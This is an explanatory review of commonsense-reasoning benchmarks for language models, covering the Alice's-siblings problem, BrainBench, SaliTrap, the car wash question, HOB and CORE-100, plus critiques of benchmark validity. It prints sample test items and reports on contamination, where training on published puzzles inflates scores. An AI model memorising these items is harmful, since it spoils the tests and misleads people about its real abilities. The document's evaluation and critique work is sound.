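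Each model answered four versions of the question about Alice's siblings, with different numbers, at least 30 times each. GPT-4 was almost never right when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but almost always right when she had four brothers and one sister. Averaged over all versions, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. The other general models in the main comparison scored below 40%, and several never answered correctly.

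Nezhurina and colleagues then asked easier questions about the same kind of family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that scored near zero on the original problem did well on all three. The last question has the same answer as the original, so the models could add one for Alice, but in the original problem they failed to count her among her brother's sisters.

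The paper describes the versions as differing only in their numbers, but two mention the brothers first and two mention the sisters first, so the swings in results can't be attributed to the numbers alone. The swings are still a sign of fragile reasoning, because changing the numbers or the order shouldn't matter to anyone who understands the family.

The team also tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Because the original problem had been public since May 2024, the team used newer versions, including one about Alice's male and female friends. The table compares accuracy on that version with accuracy on two standard benchmarks, MATH-500 (difficult school mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

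| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 60.1% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 94.5% | 65.2% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0% | 53.7% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 62.1% | 0.3% |

The friends problem is far easier for a person than anything in MATH-500, yet the models that scored high on hard problems did not always score well on this easy one. This is evidence about mathematics and science benchmarks more than about HellaSwag or WinoGrande, and it comes from a narrow family of problems, a limitation that Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge.

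The strongest models in the study, OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, did much better, averaging above 70% across three newer versions of the problem with little variation. But o3-mini dates from January 2025, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do on the problem.

### BrainBench

A single problem can't show how widespread such failures are. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions in 20 categories, based on failures found in earlier tests, online collections and Tang's own trials. In one question, a boat needs repair, the dock is 100 meters along the shore, and the model must choose whether to walk or sail. The right answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. In another, the internet connection is down, and the model must choose whether to google the problem or call the provider.

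Tang tested eight models in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.3% with extra time to reason, while GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% without extra time and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The models averaged 40% on questions like the one about the boat, which were among the hardest, and 95% on questions about exponential growth, which were the easiest. A Chinese translation lowered the average by only 2.6 points, so English wording doesn't explain most of the errors.

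The details are less reliable than the overall ranking. Tang writes that each model answered every question ten times, but the reported totals of 300 answers per model imply three. At three answers per question, a category of five questions has 15 answers per model. Tang reports that GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on physics questions when it reasoned for longer, a difference of four answers out of 15, and attributes such losses to overthinking.

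BrainBench also has no human baseline. All eight models failed three of the questions every time. Tang interprets these as shared blind spots, and they may be, but questions that every model gets wrong are also the first to check for a doubtful answer key. Giving those three questions to a few dozen people would help show which explanation is right.

### SaliTrap

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced SaliTrap, a larger and harder test of 1,145 requests that each depend on something impossible. One request asks how many trips a worker needs to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, carrying at most eight kilograms at a time, and what the trips cost at eight yuan each. A model that answers "38 trips, 304 yuan" has done the arithmetic correctly but failed to account for the sand running out of the funnel. Other requests involve paying at a supermarket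 with amusement park game tokens, or starting to study the day after tomorrow to raise the mark on an exam that is already over.

To avoid the trap, a model has to point out the impossibility and decline to carry out the task. The table shows results for six of the 12 models, as percentages of all items:

| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed it but complied | Never objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 31.1 |
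| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7 | 22.9 | 49.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 59.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 59.0 |

The paper has a separate label for responses that recognize the problem only late. Judging from its other figures, about 12% of Claude Opus 4.7's responses fit this label. The columns above already account for all of the model's responses, so these late recognitions must be included in one of them.

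Models did worse on items that contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues take this as support for what they call salience bias, in which prominent details such as prices and distances lead a model to calculate before checking whether the task makes sense. But items with more numbers may also be harder in other ways, so the pattern is at most weak evidence for this bias.

### Choosing questions because models fail them

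SaliTrap's scores are low partly because of how Wu and colleagues selected the items. They gave each draft to a "solver" model (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7). If the solver spotted the trap, another model rewrote the draft to hide the trap better. A draft could enter the benchmark only if a solver failed on it and it sounded natural enough. The team repeated the test five times to exclude accidental failures, then favored the items that had produced the worst failures. This is close to adversarial filtering, but with a chatbot instead of a classifier.

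A score on questions chosen because leading models fail them is very weak evidence of how often a model fails in ordinary use. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 everyday questions on model A, which gets 200 wrong, and turns those 200 into a benchmark. Model B gets 600 of the 10,000 wrong, but only 50 of the 200 in the benchmark. Model B therefore scores 75% on the benchmark and model A scores 0%, even though B gets three times as many of the everyday questions wrong.

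| | All 10,000 questions | The 200 selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 0% |
| Model B | 94% | 75% |

The benchmark makes model B look far better, although it fails three times as often. The effect in SaliTrap is weaker, because an item had to fool only one of the four solvers. But all four are among the 12 models tested, so the selection may have put them at a disadvantage. (Claude Opus 4.7 came first anyway.)

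Wu and colleagues say SaliTrap is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are. The same caution applies to the other tests. Tang drew BrainBench's categories from known failures, and SimpleBench's questions were meant to be hard for the models of the time. Such tests can show that a kind of failure exists, and sometimes what triggers it, but a headline figure such as 54.8% depends on how hard the builders searched for failures.

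### From a wrong answer to missing common sense

Even a genuine, repeatable failure doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they actually do on a given occasion. A tired person who puts the milk in the cupboard still knows where milk belongs. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines. He argued that people and machines can behave differently on a test without differing in the underlying ability, and that a fair comparison has to place them under similar constraints.

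A model may fail a trick question because it misjudges what the questioner wants. The sand request gives the width of the funnel's opening and the length of the worker's stride, and ends with an instruction to ignore the funnel's weight. It reads like a school problem, and students are generally expected to accept the premise of a school problem. Many people might calculate the trips too, but Wu and colleagues didn't test any people. Their scoring can also count a response as a failure if it warns that the funnel won't hold sand and then calculates the trips anyway, although some users would find that response helpful.

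This doesn't excuse the failures on the question about Alice's sisters. The questioner wants the same thing in all four versions, yet GPT-4 almost always solved one version and almost never solved another.

A model may also have the knowledge but not apply it. To test this, Wu and colleagues returned to responses in which a model had noticed the trap but complied. They asked four of the models, without the task, whether the impossible element was possible. Between 90% and 97% of the new answers correctly explained why it wasn't. Adding a mild hint to the original request worked almost as well for three of the models, but only 60% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers conclude that the bias is a failure of "elicitation, not competence".

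The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. It covered only responses that had already identified the problem, so the models could be expected to explain it when asked. It left out the responses that never raised an objection, where the knowledge is most likely to be missing. Those made up 60% of all items for DeepSeek-R1.

A second experiment covers the whole benchmark and is better evidence. Before each request, the team told the model to check whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic requirements. GLM-5.1 then avoided the trap in 57% of items, up from 26%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 43%, up from 13%. The share of items on which the model never objected fell from 27% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43% to 5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two models, at least, could evidently make most of the missing objections when told to check. However, SaliTrap contains no sensible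 requests for comparison, so the instruction may also make the models object to tasks that are possible.

There is a good argument that these failures show a real weakness in common sense reasoning, even if the model has all the facts. A large part of common sense reasoning is bringing unstated knowledge to mind without a reminder. Someone who knows that funnels have holes but takes one to fetch sand has shown poor common sense, even if they could answer a quiz question about funnels. The weakness is narrower than ignorance, and a sentence of instruction can partly correct it.

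The distinction between performance and competence also applies to success. A model that picks the right HellaSwag ending because the wrong ones sound machine-written has performed well without showing competence. It would be inconsistent to dismiss a model's failures as mere performance while taking its high scores as proof of ability, or the reverse.

### When the scores go up

Trick questions attract attention, and model developers can see them too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in June 2024, a month after the problem about Alice's sisters was published, and solved nearly every version of it. The model also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but its accuracy collapsed on an unpublished variant that mentions both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem had leaked into the model's training data.

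To show that leakage could produce this pattern, the researchers fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that problem but stayed low on the variant with Alice and Bob. Training on a published puzzle can therefore make a model appear to have a general skill. This doesn't prove that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had seen the puzzle, and a single month left little time for that. The variant may simply have been harder for Claude.

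Developers can also train a model on trick questions that aren't copied from any particular test. The model might then learn that a short question with an odd detail usually hides a catch. That would help it on SimpleBench and BrainBench, and might make it better at checking whether a request makes sense. The model might equally start looking for catches where there are none.

As with HellaSwag, selection can also exaggerate later progress. Like model B in the example above, a newer model with different weaknesses will tend to score higher even if it makes just as many mistakes overall. This will probably account for part of any early rise in SaliTrap scores.

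The rise in SimpleBench scores from 42% to 87% in two years is hard to explain by these effects alone, since models from several developers made large, steady gains. New questions provide a better check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presented 544 easy prompts, some with images, chosen partly because a failure would surprise people. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants.

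Most of the drop in the second figure may reflect occasional slips. If consistency requires four correct answers, a model that independently gets each one right 97% of the time would get all four right in about 89% of cases. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which the older commonsense benchmarks don't test. Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of the prompts, so copied questions are less likely to inflate later scores on the rest.

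## The car wash question and tests with paired versions

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash a car. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. *About the AI Roundtable* (Wunderlich) notes that other people who tried the question got differing answers, possibly because of their personal settings or the chatbots' memories of earlier conversations.

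### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, ran a more orderly test for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason, with no other instructions. Asked once, 11 of the 53 chose driving. Each model then answered ten more times:

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
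|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The five models that were always right were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's result is surprising because the later and more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving in the first test on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It gave the same argument in the next ten runs but concluded each time that the owner should walk.

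Ten answers are also too few to establish that a model is reliable, since a model that is right 80% of the time will get all ten right about one time in nine. And all ten answers are to the same question, which some models may just happen to handle well.

For comparison, the survey company Rapidata gave the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. Wunderlich writes that 48 of the 53 models did worse, but seven scored above 71.5%, so 46 did worse. Those 46 include GPT-5, which answered correctly seven times out of ten, practically the same as the human result.

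With 10,000 participants, sampling error is below half a percentage point, but it's unclear what the figure measures. Wunderlich describes the participants as having "two buttons and no time to think". Unlike the models, which had to give reasons, they gave none. If everyone who considered the question chose driving and everyone else pressed a button at random, 57% of participants must have pressed at random. Some probably did, but others may have imagined that the car was already at the car wash. The survey is reasonable evidence that people often get the question wrong when they answer quickly, but not that more than a quarter of them don't know a car wash needs a car.

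### Changing the instructions

Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version with the car wash 100 meters away, 20 times under each of several sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| The same, with facts about the user, including that the car is parked at home | 30% |
| Act as an expert adviser and describe the situation, task, action and result | 85% |
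| All of these, with further background | 100% |

Making Claude state the task helped more than telling it where the car was. With the four-step instruction, Claude described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with the four-step instruction. Jo then put the same four steps inside the more than 60 lines of instructions for a real interview coaching product. Claude answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another. Jo blames phrases such as "Lead with specifics", which seem to have made Claude answer before working through the steps. In one response, it recommended walking and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the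 car wash.

These small studies of two Claude models show that the instructions can determine the answer. They are weaker evidence that the four steps improve reasoning, because driving was always the right answer. An instruction that only made Claude favor driving would have led to equally high scores, although the task statements make that explanation less likely.

### What "drive" leaves open

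*The Model Says Walk* starts from the problem that the original question doesn't show whether a model answered "drive" because the car had to be washed or because it tends to favor driving. Suppose the owner is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card. The car can now stay at home, so walking is the sensible choice. A model that answered "drive" because the car had to be washed should change its answer, while one that tends to favor driving will answer "drive" again.

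In a poll on Opper's website, *I want to wash my car*, the car wash is 8,500 meters away, and 44 of 46 votes were for driving. A model can easily get this version right without mentioning the car. Amazon's Nova Lite, for example, explained only that 8.5 kilometers is a long walk.

*The Model Says Walk*, mostly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the need to bring the car as a hidden constraint, an unstated requirement that rules out the tempting option. It tests whether models change their decision when the constraint is removed, using a range of distances, a broad set of 500 prompts and a smaller set of matched pairs.

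### Varying the distance

For the distance test they used seven models whose probabilities are available to outside researchers. After each question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

At the standard distance of 100 meters, six of the seven models had positive scores, meaning they favored walking, in all six wordings of the car wash question. The same six did almost as badly on two similar questions, about filling a tank and replacing a flat tire. Across all three questions, they got 9 of 108 prompts right. The seventh model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right.

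The team then moved the car wash to 14 distances between 10 meters and 100 kilometers, and did the same with a coffee shop, where no car is needed. If the constraint settled the matter, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance, and the researchers expected a flat line. If the constraint were just one influence among others, the car wash curve would look like the coffee curve moved downward by some amount δ:

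car wash score ≈ coffee shop score + δ, with δ below zero

The second description fitted better. All seven car wash curves fell as the distance grew, much as the coffee curves did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. On average, they were lower by 2.0 to 10.1. The table shows four of the models:

| Model | Score at 10 m, car wash | Score at 10 m, coffee | Favors driving from, car wash | Favors driving from, coffee |
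|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

Qwen3-32B favors walking to wash a car until the car wash is two kilometers away. For coffee, it favors walking up to five kilometers, so the purpose of the trip makes a difference, but not enough to outweigh a short distance. Because only the distance changes along each curve, this is more direct evidence for the salience bias that Wu and colleagues proposed to explain failures on SaliTrap.

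GPT-OSS-120B favored driving at every distance. The researchers argue that it was not reasoning about the constraint either, because its curve also fell with distance and it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away. A modest shift toward driving was therefore enough to make it favor the correct answer at every distance.

The decision doesn't require as much as that argument assumes. Someone who knows that the car has to come along may still feel surer about driving 20 kilometers than 20 meters, so a sloping curve that never rises above zero is compatible with understanding the constraint. The high correlations are also not very surprising, because any two curves that fall steadily will be strongly correlated. The shift is not very constant either. For Qwen3-8B, it is 8.8 at 10 meters and 4.9 on average.

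The scores also measure a model's preference before it writes any reasoning, and the answer it would give can differ. GPT-OSS-20B favored walking to the coffee shop even when it was 100 kilometers away. GPT-OSS-120B passed the car wash question in all six wordings here but was right only once in ten runs of Opper's test. The sweeps are good evidence that distance strongly influences these seven models, but not of how often a chatbot gives bad advice.

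### A stress test with 500 prompts

The Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB, covers more everyday decisions. Each scenario has a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, and one of five types of hidden constraint. The researchers collected ten free-form answers to each prompt from 14 models, and another language model graded them. Its verdicts matched those of two human annotators in about 90% of a sample. The table gives the average accuracy on the 142 basic prompts in which the constraint applies:

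| Constraint | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tire can't be driven | 93.3% |
| Scope | A gas station may not repair tires | 83.9% |
| Procedure | The store is closed | 81.7% |

Average accuracy was 84.2%, so models usually handle hidden constraints correctly and the car wash question is not typical. They do much worse when the constraint is that an object has to be somewhere. GPT-5.4 got 60.6% of these prompts right and Llama 4 Scout got 29.4%. Stronger cues also led to more mistakes. On 19 scenarios with three versions of the same cue, accuracy fell from 84.3% with the weakest version to 70.0% with the strongest.

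HOB also has 141 rewritten prompts without the constraint, and average accuracy on these was lower, at 73.9%. This suggests that some models favor the cautious option whether or not they need to. (GPT-OSS-120B did better on the rewritten prompts, with 87.2% against 70.6% on the basic ones, which doesn't fit the explanation of its success in the distance test.) But the rewriting changed too much to support a firm conclusion. The original car wash prompt mentions a road trip the next day, while its counterpart mentions a friend's birthday and a gift card. Only four of the 100 such pairs the team checked met the standard it later set for a minimal edit.

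### One hundred matched pairs

CORE-100 has 100 scenarios, each with a version in which the constraint applies and one in which a small edit removes it. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. The two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average and by two words at most.

The researchers started with 141 candidates, drafted with Claude's help. Five annotators from a pool of 22, all trained and paid, judged each version of each scenario, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A pair qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in each version and the edit reversed their choice. Two other annotators had to confirm that nothing else had changed. The team fixed its analysis in advance and froze each batch of scenarios before any model saw it.

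One of the candidates that failed these checks is labeled A1-001, which is HOB's label for the car wash scenario, so the question that started the discussion apparently did not make it into CORE-100 in that form. The only recorded reason is that it failed again after a rewrite, so the problem may have been in the version where walking is the right answer.

Ten models answered each version seven times, choosing between two labeled options. Let p_with be how often a model chooses the cautious option (driving, in the car wash example) when the constraint applies, and p_without how often it does so when the constraint is gone. The first should be 1 and the second 0. The researchers combine them into two scores:

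selectivity = p_with − p_without

balanced accuracy = ½ × (p_with + 1 − p_without)

A model that always answers "drive" has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as a model that answers by coin toss. It would get 100% under ordinary scoring, which uses only questions where the constraint applies.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time the constraint applied and 18% of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1.00 + 0.82) = 0.91. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% of the time when it didn't, which gives a selectivity of 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.92 + 0.69), or about 0.81. Balanced accuracy is therefore 11 points lower than accuracy on the constrained versions alone for GPT-5.4, and nine points lower for Opus 4.6.

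Both measures average over all the answers, while the paired scoring of Winograd schemas requires a model to get both versions of a pair right.

### How the ranking changed

| Model | p_with | p_without | Selectivity | Rank by p_with | Rank by selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2 (tied) | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 2 (tied) | 3 |
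| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 10 | 10 |
| Human annotators | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | | |

All ten models applied a constraint that wasn't there more often than they overlooked a real one, so ordinary scoring overstated every model's performance. Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fourth. It mostly chose the cautious option in both versions of 19 of the 100 scenarios, and in no scenario did it mostly miss the constraint.

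The order near the top is uncertain, however. The 95% confidence interval for selectivity runs from 0.82 to 0.92 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 0.74 to 0.89 for Opus 4.6. The gap between these models and GPT-5.4 or Llama 4 Scout is much more certain.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded the human figure, and by too little to mean much. The human figure is also too high, because scenarios were dropped when the same annotators disagreed on them. A new group of people would probably be less selective on the same 100 pairs, so more models might match them.

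The models again did worst on presence scenarios. When the constraint applied, they chose the right action in 73% of answers to these scenarios, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other types. In one scenario, a car needs new tires put on at a shop across the street, and the models chose to drive in only 46% of answers on average. GPT-5.4 scored 47% on presence scenarios, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored 96%, so the paper's conclusion that leading models "have not solved the car-wash problem" is too general. There are also only 16 presence scenarios.

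Models that missed a constraint usually respected it once someone mentioned it. For instance, adding that the couch was far too heavy to carry helped much more than adding that it had a light gray cover. Across the benchmark, relevant details raised accuracy more than irrelevant ones did, by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, while Opus 4.6 had no room to improve.

One could reasonably object to giving the two errors equal weight. Someone who drives 50 meters for a gift card wastes a little fuel, but someone who walks to get a car washed has to go back for the car. A model that leans toward the cautious option may be giving sensible advice when the details are unclear. This affects how bad the models' errors are in practice, but ordinary scoring still isn't evidence of reasoning, since a model that always chose the cautious option would get the same score.

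The versions without a constraint may also have been slightly harder to read. Annotators rated them 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with about 4.0 to 4.2 for the others. A sentence written around a couch can sound odd with a lamp in it, and the odd wording may have caused some of the unnecessary caution.

### Do better prompts help?

A prompt that makes a model more cautious everywhere will look like an improvement on any test where caution is always right. The researchers therefore tried three general instructions on four models and measured the change in selectivity. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps or resources raised selectivity by 0.04, the only statistically reliable gain among the 12 combinations. Six of the 12 estimates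 were negative.

A fourth instruction asked the model to imagine that the most prominent place or resource was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy stayed almost the same when the constraint applied, so ordinary scoring would not have revealed the harm. But R1 became far more likely to apply constraints that weren't there, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. The same could have happened with the instruction that helped models avoid SaliTrap's traps.

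The paper says more broadly that the apparent gains from fixes largely disappear under paired scoring. Its main example is the instruction to list necessary conditions, which raised GPT-5.4's score on HOB by nine points. HOB counts a prompt as correct only if all ten answers are right, while CORE-100 averages over individual answers. The next table splits the results by type of question.

| Test and model | Constraint applies: before → after | Constraint removed: before → after |
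|---|---|---|
| HOB, GPT-5.4 | 72% → 82% | 59% → 71% |
| HOB, Llama 4 Scout | 67% → 57% | 28% → 58% |
| CORE-100, GPT-5.4 | 92% → 92% | 69% → 65% |

Llama 4 Scout's total on HOB rose by almost seven points even though it became worse at noticing constraints, which is a good reason to report the two types separately. GPT-5.4, by contrast, improved on both types on HOB, so greater caution can't explain its gain. The two benchmarks differ in format, grading and how closely their pairs match, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't say which difference matters. Listing conditions may help GPT-5.4 give consistent free-form advice but not help it choose between two options.

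Grading can introduce the same mistake as a bad prompt. The team had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers whose correctness was already known. When the grading instructions described the hidden constraint for both versions of a scenario, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where the constraint no longer applied. When the instructions gave only the question, the right answer and the response, it made no errors.

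### Models released since

CORE-100 tested the July 2026 versions of the models, using a forced choice and each provider's default reasoning settings. A user who asks for advice gets a free-form answer, which can differ from the model's forced choice. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll in which 35 models answered in their own words, 22 recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, recommended walking.

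Fixed options did not consistently make the question easier in polls on Opper. Claude Opus 4.8 told the owner to walk when it answered in its own words and to drive when it chose from fixed options. GPT-5.5 did the opposite. Each result is a single answer from an undated poll set up by a user, so chance may account for the changes.

Several newer models get the question right. In another Opper poll, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 all chose driving. But the question has been famous since February. In the poll with open answers, Perplexity's Sonar Pro identified it as the "car wash test" and explained why other models fail. Fable 5, in the other poll, called it a "classic trick question" and also gave the correct reason, that the car has to be there. Asking Fable 5 about the gift card as well would help show whether it had worked this out or had learned what to say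 about car washes.

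## Whether commonsense scores predict performance on other tasks

A benchmark with flawed questions can still be useful if the models that score higher on it also do better at other tasks. Researchers disagree about whether to expect this of any fixed set of questions, especially for an ability as broad as common sense.

### The museum of everything

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that it is a mistake to treat a benchmark as a measure of a general ability, because every dataset is finite and reflects its builders' choices. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, but its last door, labeled "Everything Else", leads outside.

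A high score on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, or GLUE, a set of language tests, shows that a system can handle those particular pictures or tasks, but not that it recognizes objects or understands language in general. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's builders asked colleagues for ideas, received 30, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing.

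The argument applies especially to common sense, which depends on knowledge of the world. Raji and colleagues point out that this knowledge is open-ended, while knowledge of a language is fairly self-contained. They don't think larger benchmarks would help, because those would still be incomplete. They would keep benchmarks for specific, practical tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analyzing errors or removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

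Like any exam, a commonsense benchmark covers only a sample of its subject. Its scores may still predict performance on other tasks, just as a driving test on a few streets gives some indication of how a person will drive on others. Researchers can test whether they do. A more serious problem is that nobody has mapped out the whole of common sense, so nobody can check whether a benchmark's questions represent it fairly.

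### Repairing benchmarks

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that tests of language understanding are "broken" but think researchers can repair them. They propose four criteria:

- A good score should mean that the model handles the task reliably, at least for the same kind of text.
- The answer key should be accurate, and the scoring should deal properly with ambiguous questions.
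- The test should be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter.
- The test should reveal harmful social biases and not reward them.

The third criterion becomes more expensive to meet as models improve. Going from 80% to 81% accuracy eliminates 5% of a model's errors, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%, but detecting the second change takes about 100 times as many questions. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions.

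Validity, the first criterion, is the hardest to check, and they "know of no simple test" for it. But if a benchmark is valid, they note, a clear improvement on it should come with a similar improvement on any other reasonable test of the same task and kind of text, which researchers can look for. They also warn that choosing questions because a current model fails them can remove whole skills from a test if the model already has them.

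The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for well-defined tasks, and Bowman and Dahl expect a benchmark to be valid only for a particular task, language variety and subject area. Common sense isn't limited in these ways, so by either standard, a fully repaired HellaSwag would be a good test of choosing plausible endings for captions and how-to articles, but any wider claim would need separate evidence.

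### What benchmark builders usually check

Few builders supply that evidence. For the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks of all kinds, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024:

| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of a similar kind | 35.2% |
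| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were of concepts whose meaning is disputed. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers that only argued that their tasks resemble real ones. The percentages are also approximate, because agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

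Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability, measure nothing else, choose representative questions, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyze errors, and justify the claim of validity. They mention commonsense reasoning as a case where reasoning is hard to separate from knowledge. When a test requires knowledge it isn't meant to measure, they advise testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores.

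In *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell draws on psychology for better evaluation methods. The essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* explains the principles, which are to watch for one's own tendency to see human qualities in machines, run control experiments, vary the questions, investigate how a system reaches its answers, separate performance from competence, and study failures.

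One of the essay's examples is a 2007 study in which infants watched one puppet push a climber up a hill and another push it down. Nearly all of them then reached for the helper. A second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helper's scenes. In a control experiment where the climber bounced in both kinds of scene, the infants had no preference. A replication in 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper either.

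Mitchell also writes that benchmark scores rarely predict what a model can do in the real world, but supports this with examples rather than a systematic comparison. Gevers and Daelemans made such a comparison for commonsense benchmarks in August 2026, although the other tasks they used were also short tests.

### Twenty-three models and eight tasks

The study covers four commonsense benchmarks (WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and PIQA) and a revised version of each. GoldenSwag and the revised Social IQA leave out faulty questions, while WinoWhat and the revised PIQA reword the original questions.

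Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 models from six families: Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral. Three control tests covered grammar, graduate-level science, and a mixture of algebra, logic and college mathematics. Finally, the models took eight tests that depend on unstated everyday knowledge:

| Task | What the model has to work out | Items |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character with wrong information believes | about 192 |
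| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a remark contains | about 100 |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | about 201 |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating it | about 121 |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is meant as a request | about 64 |
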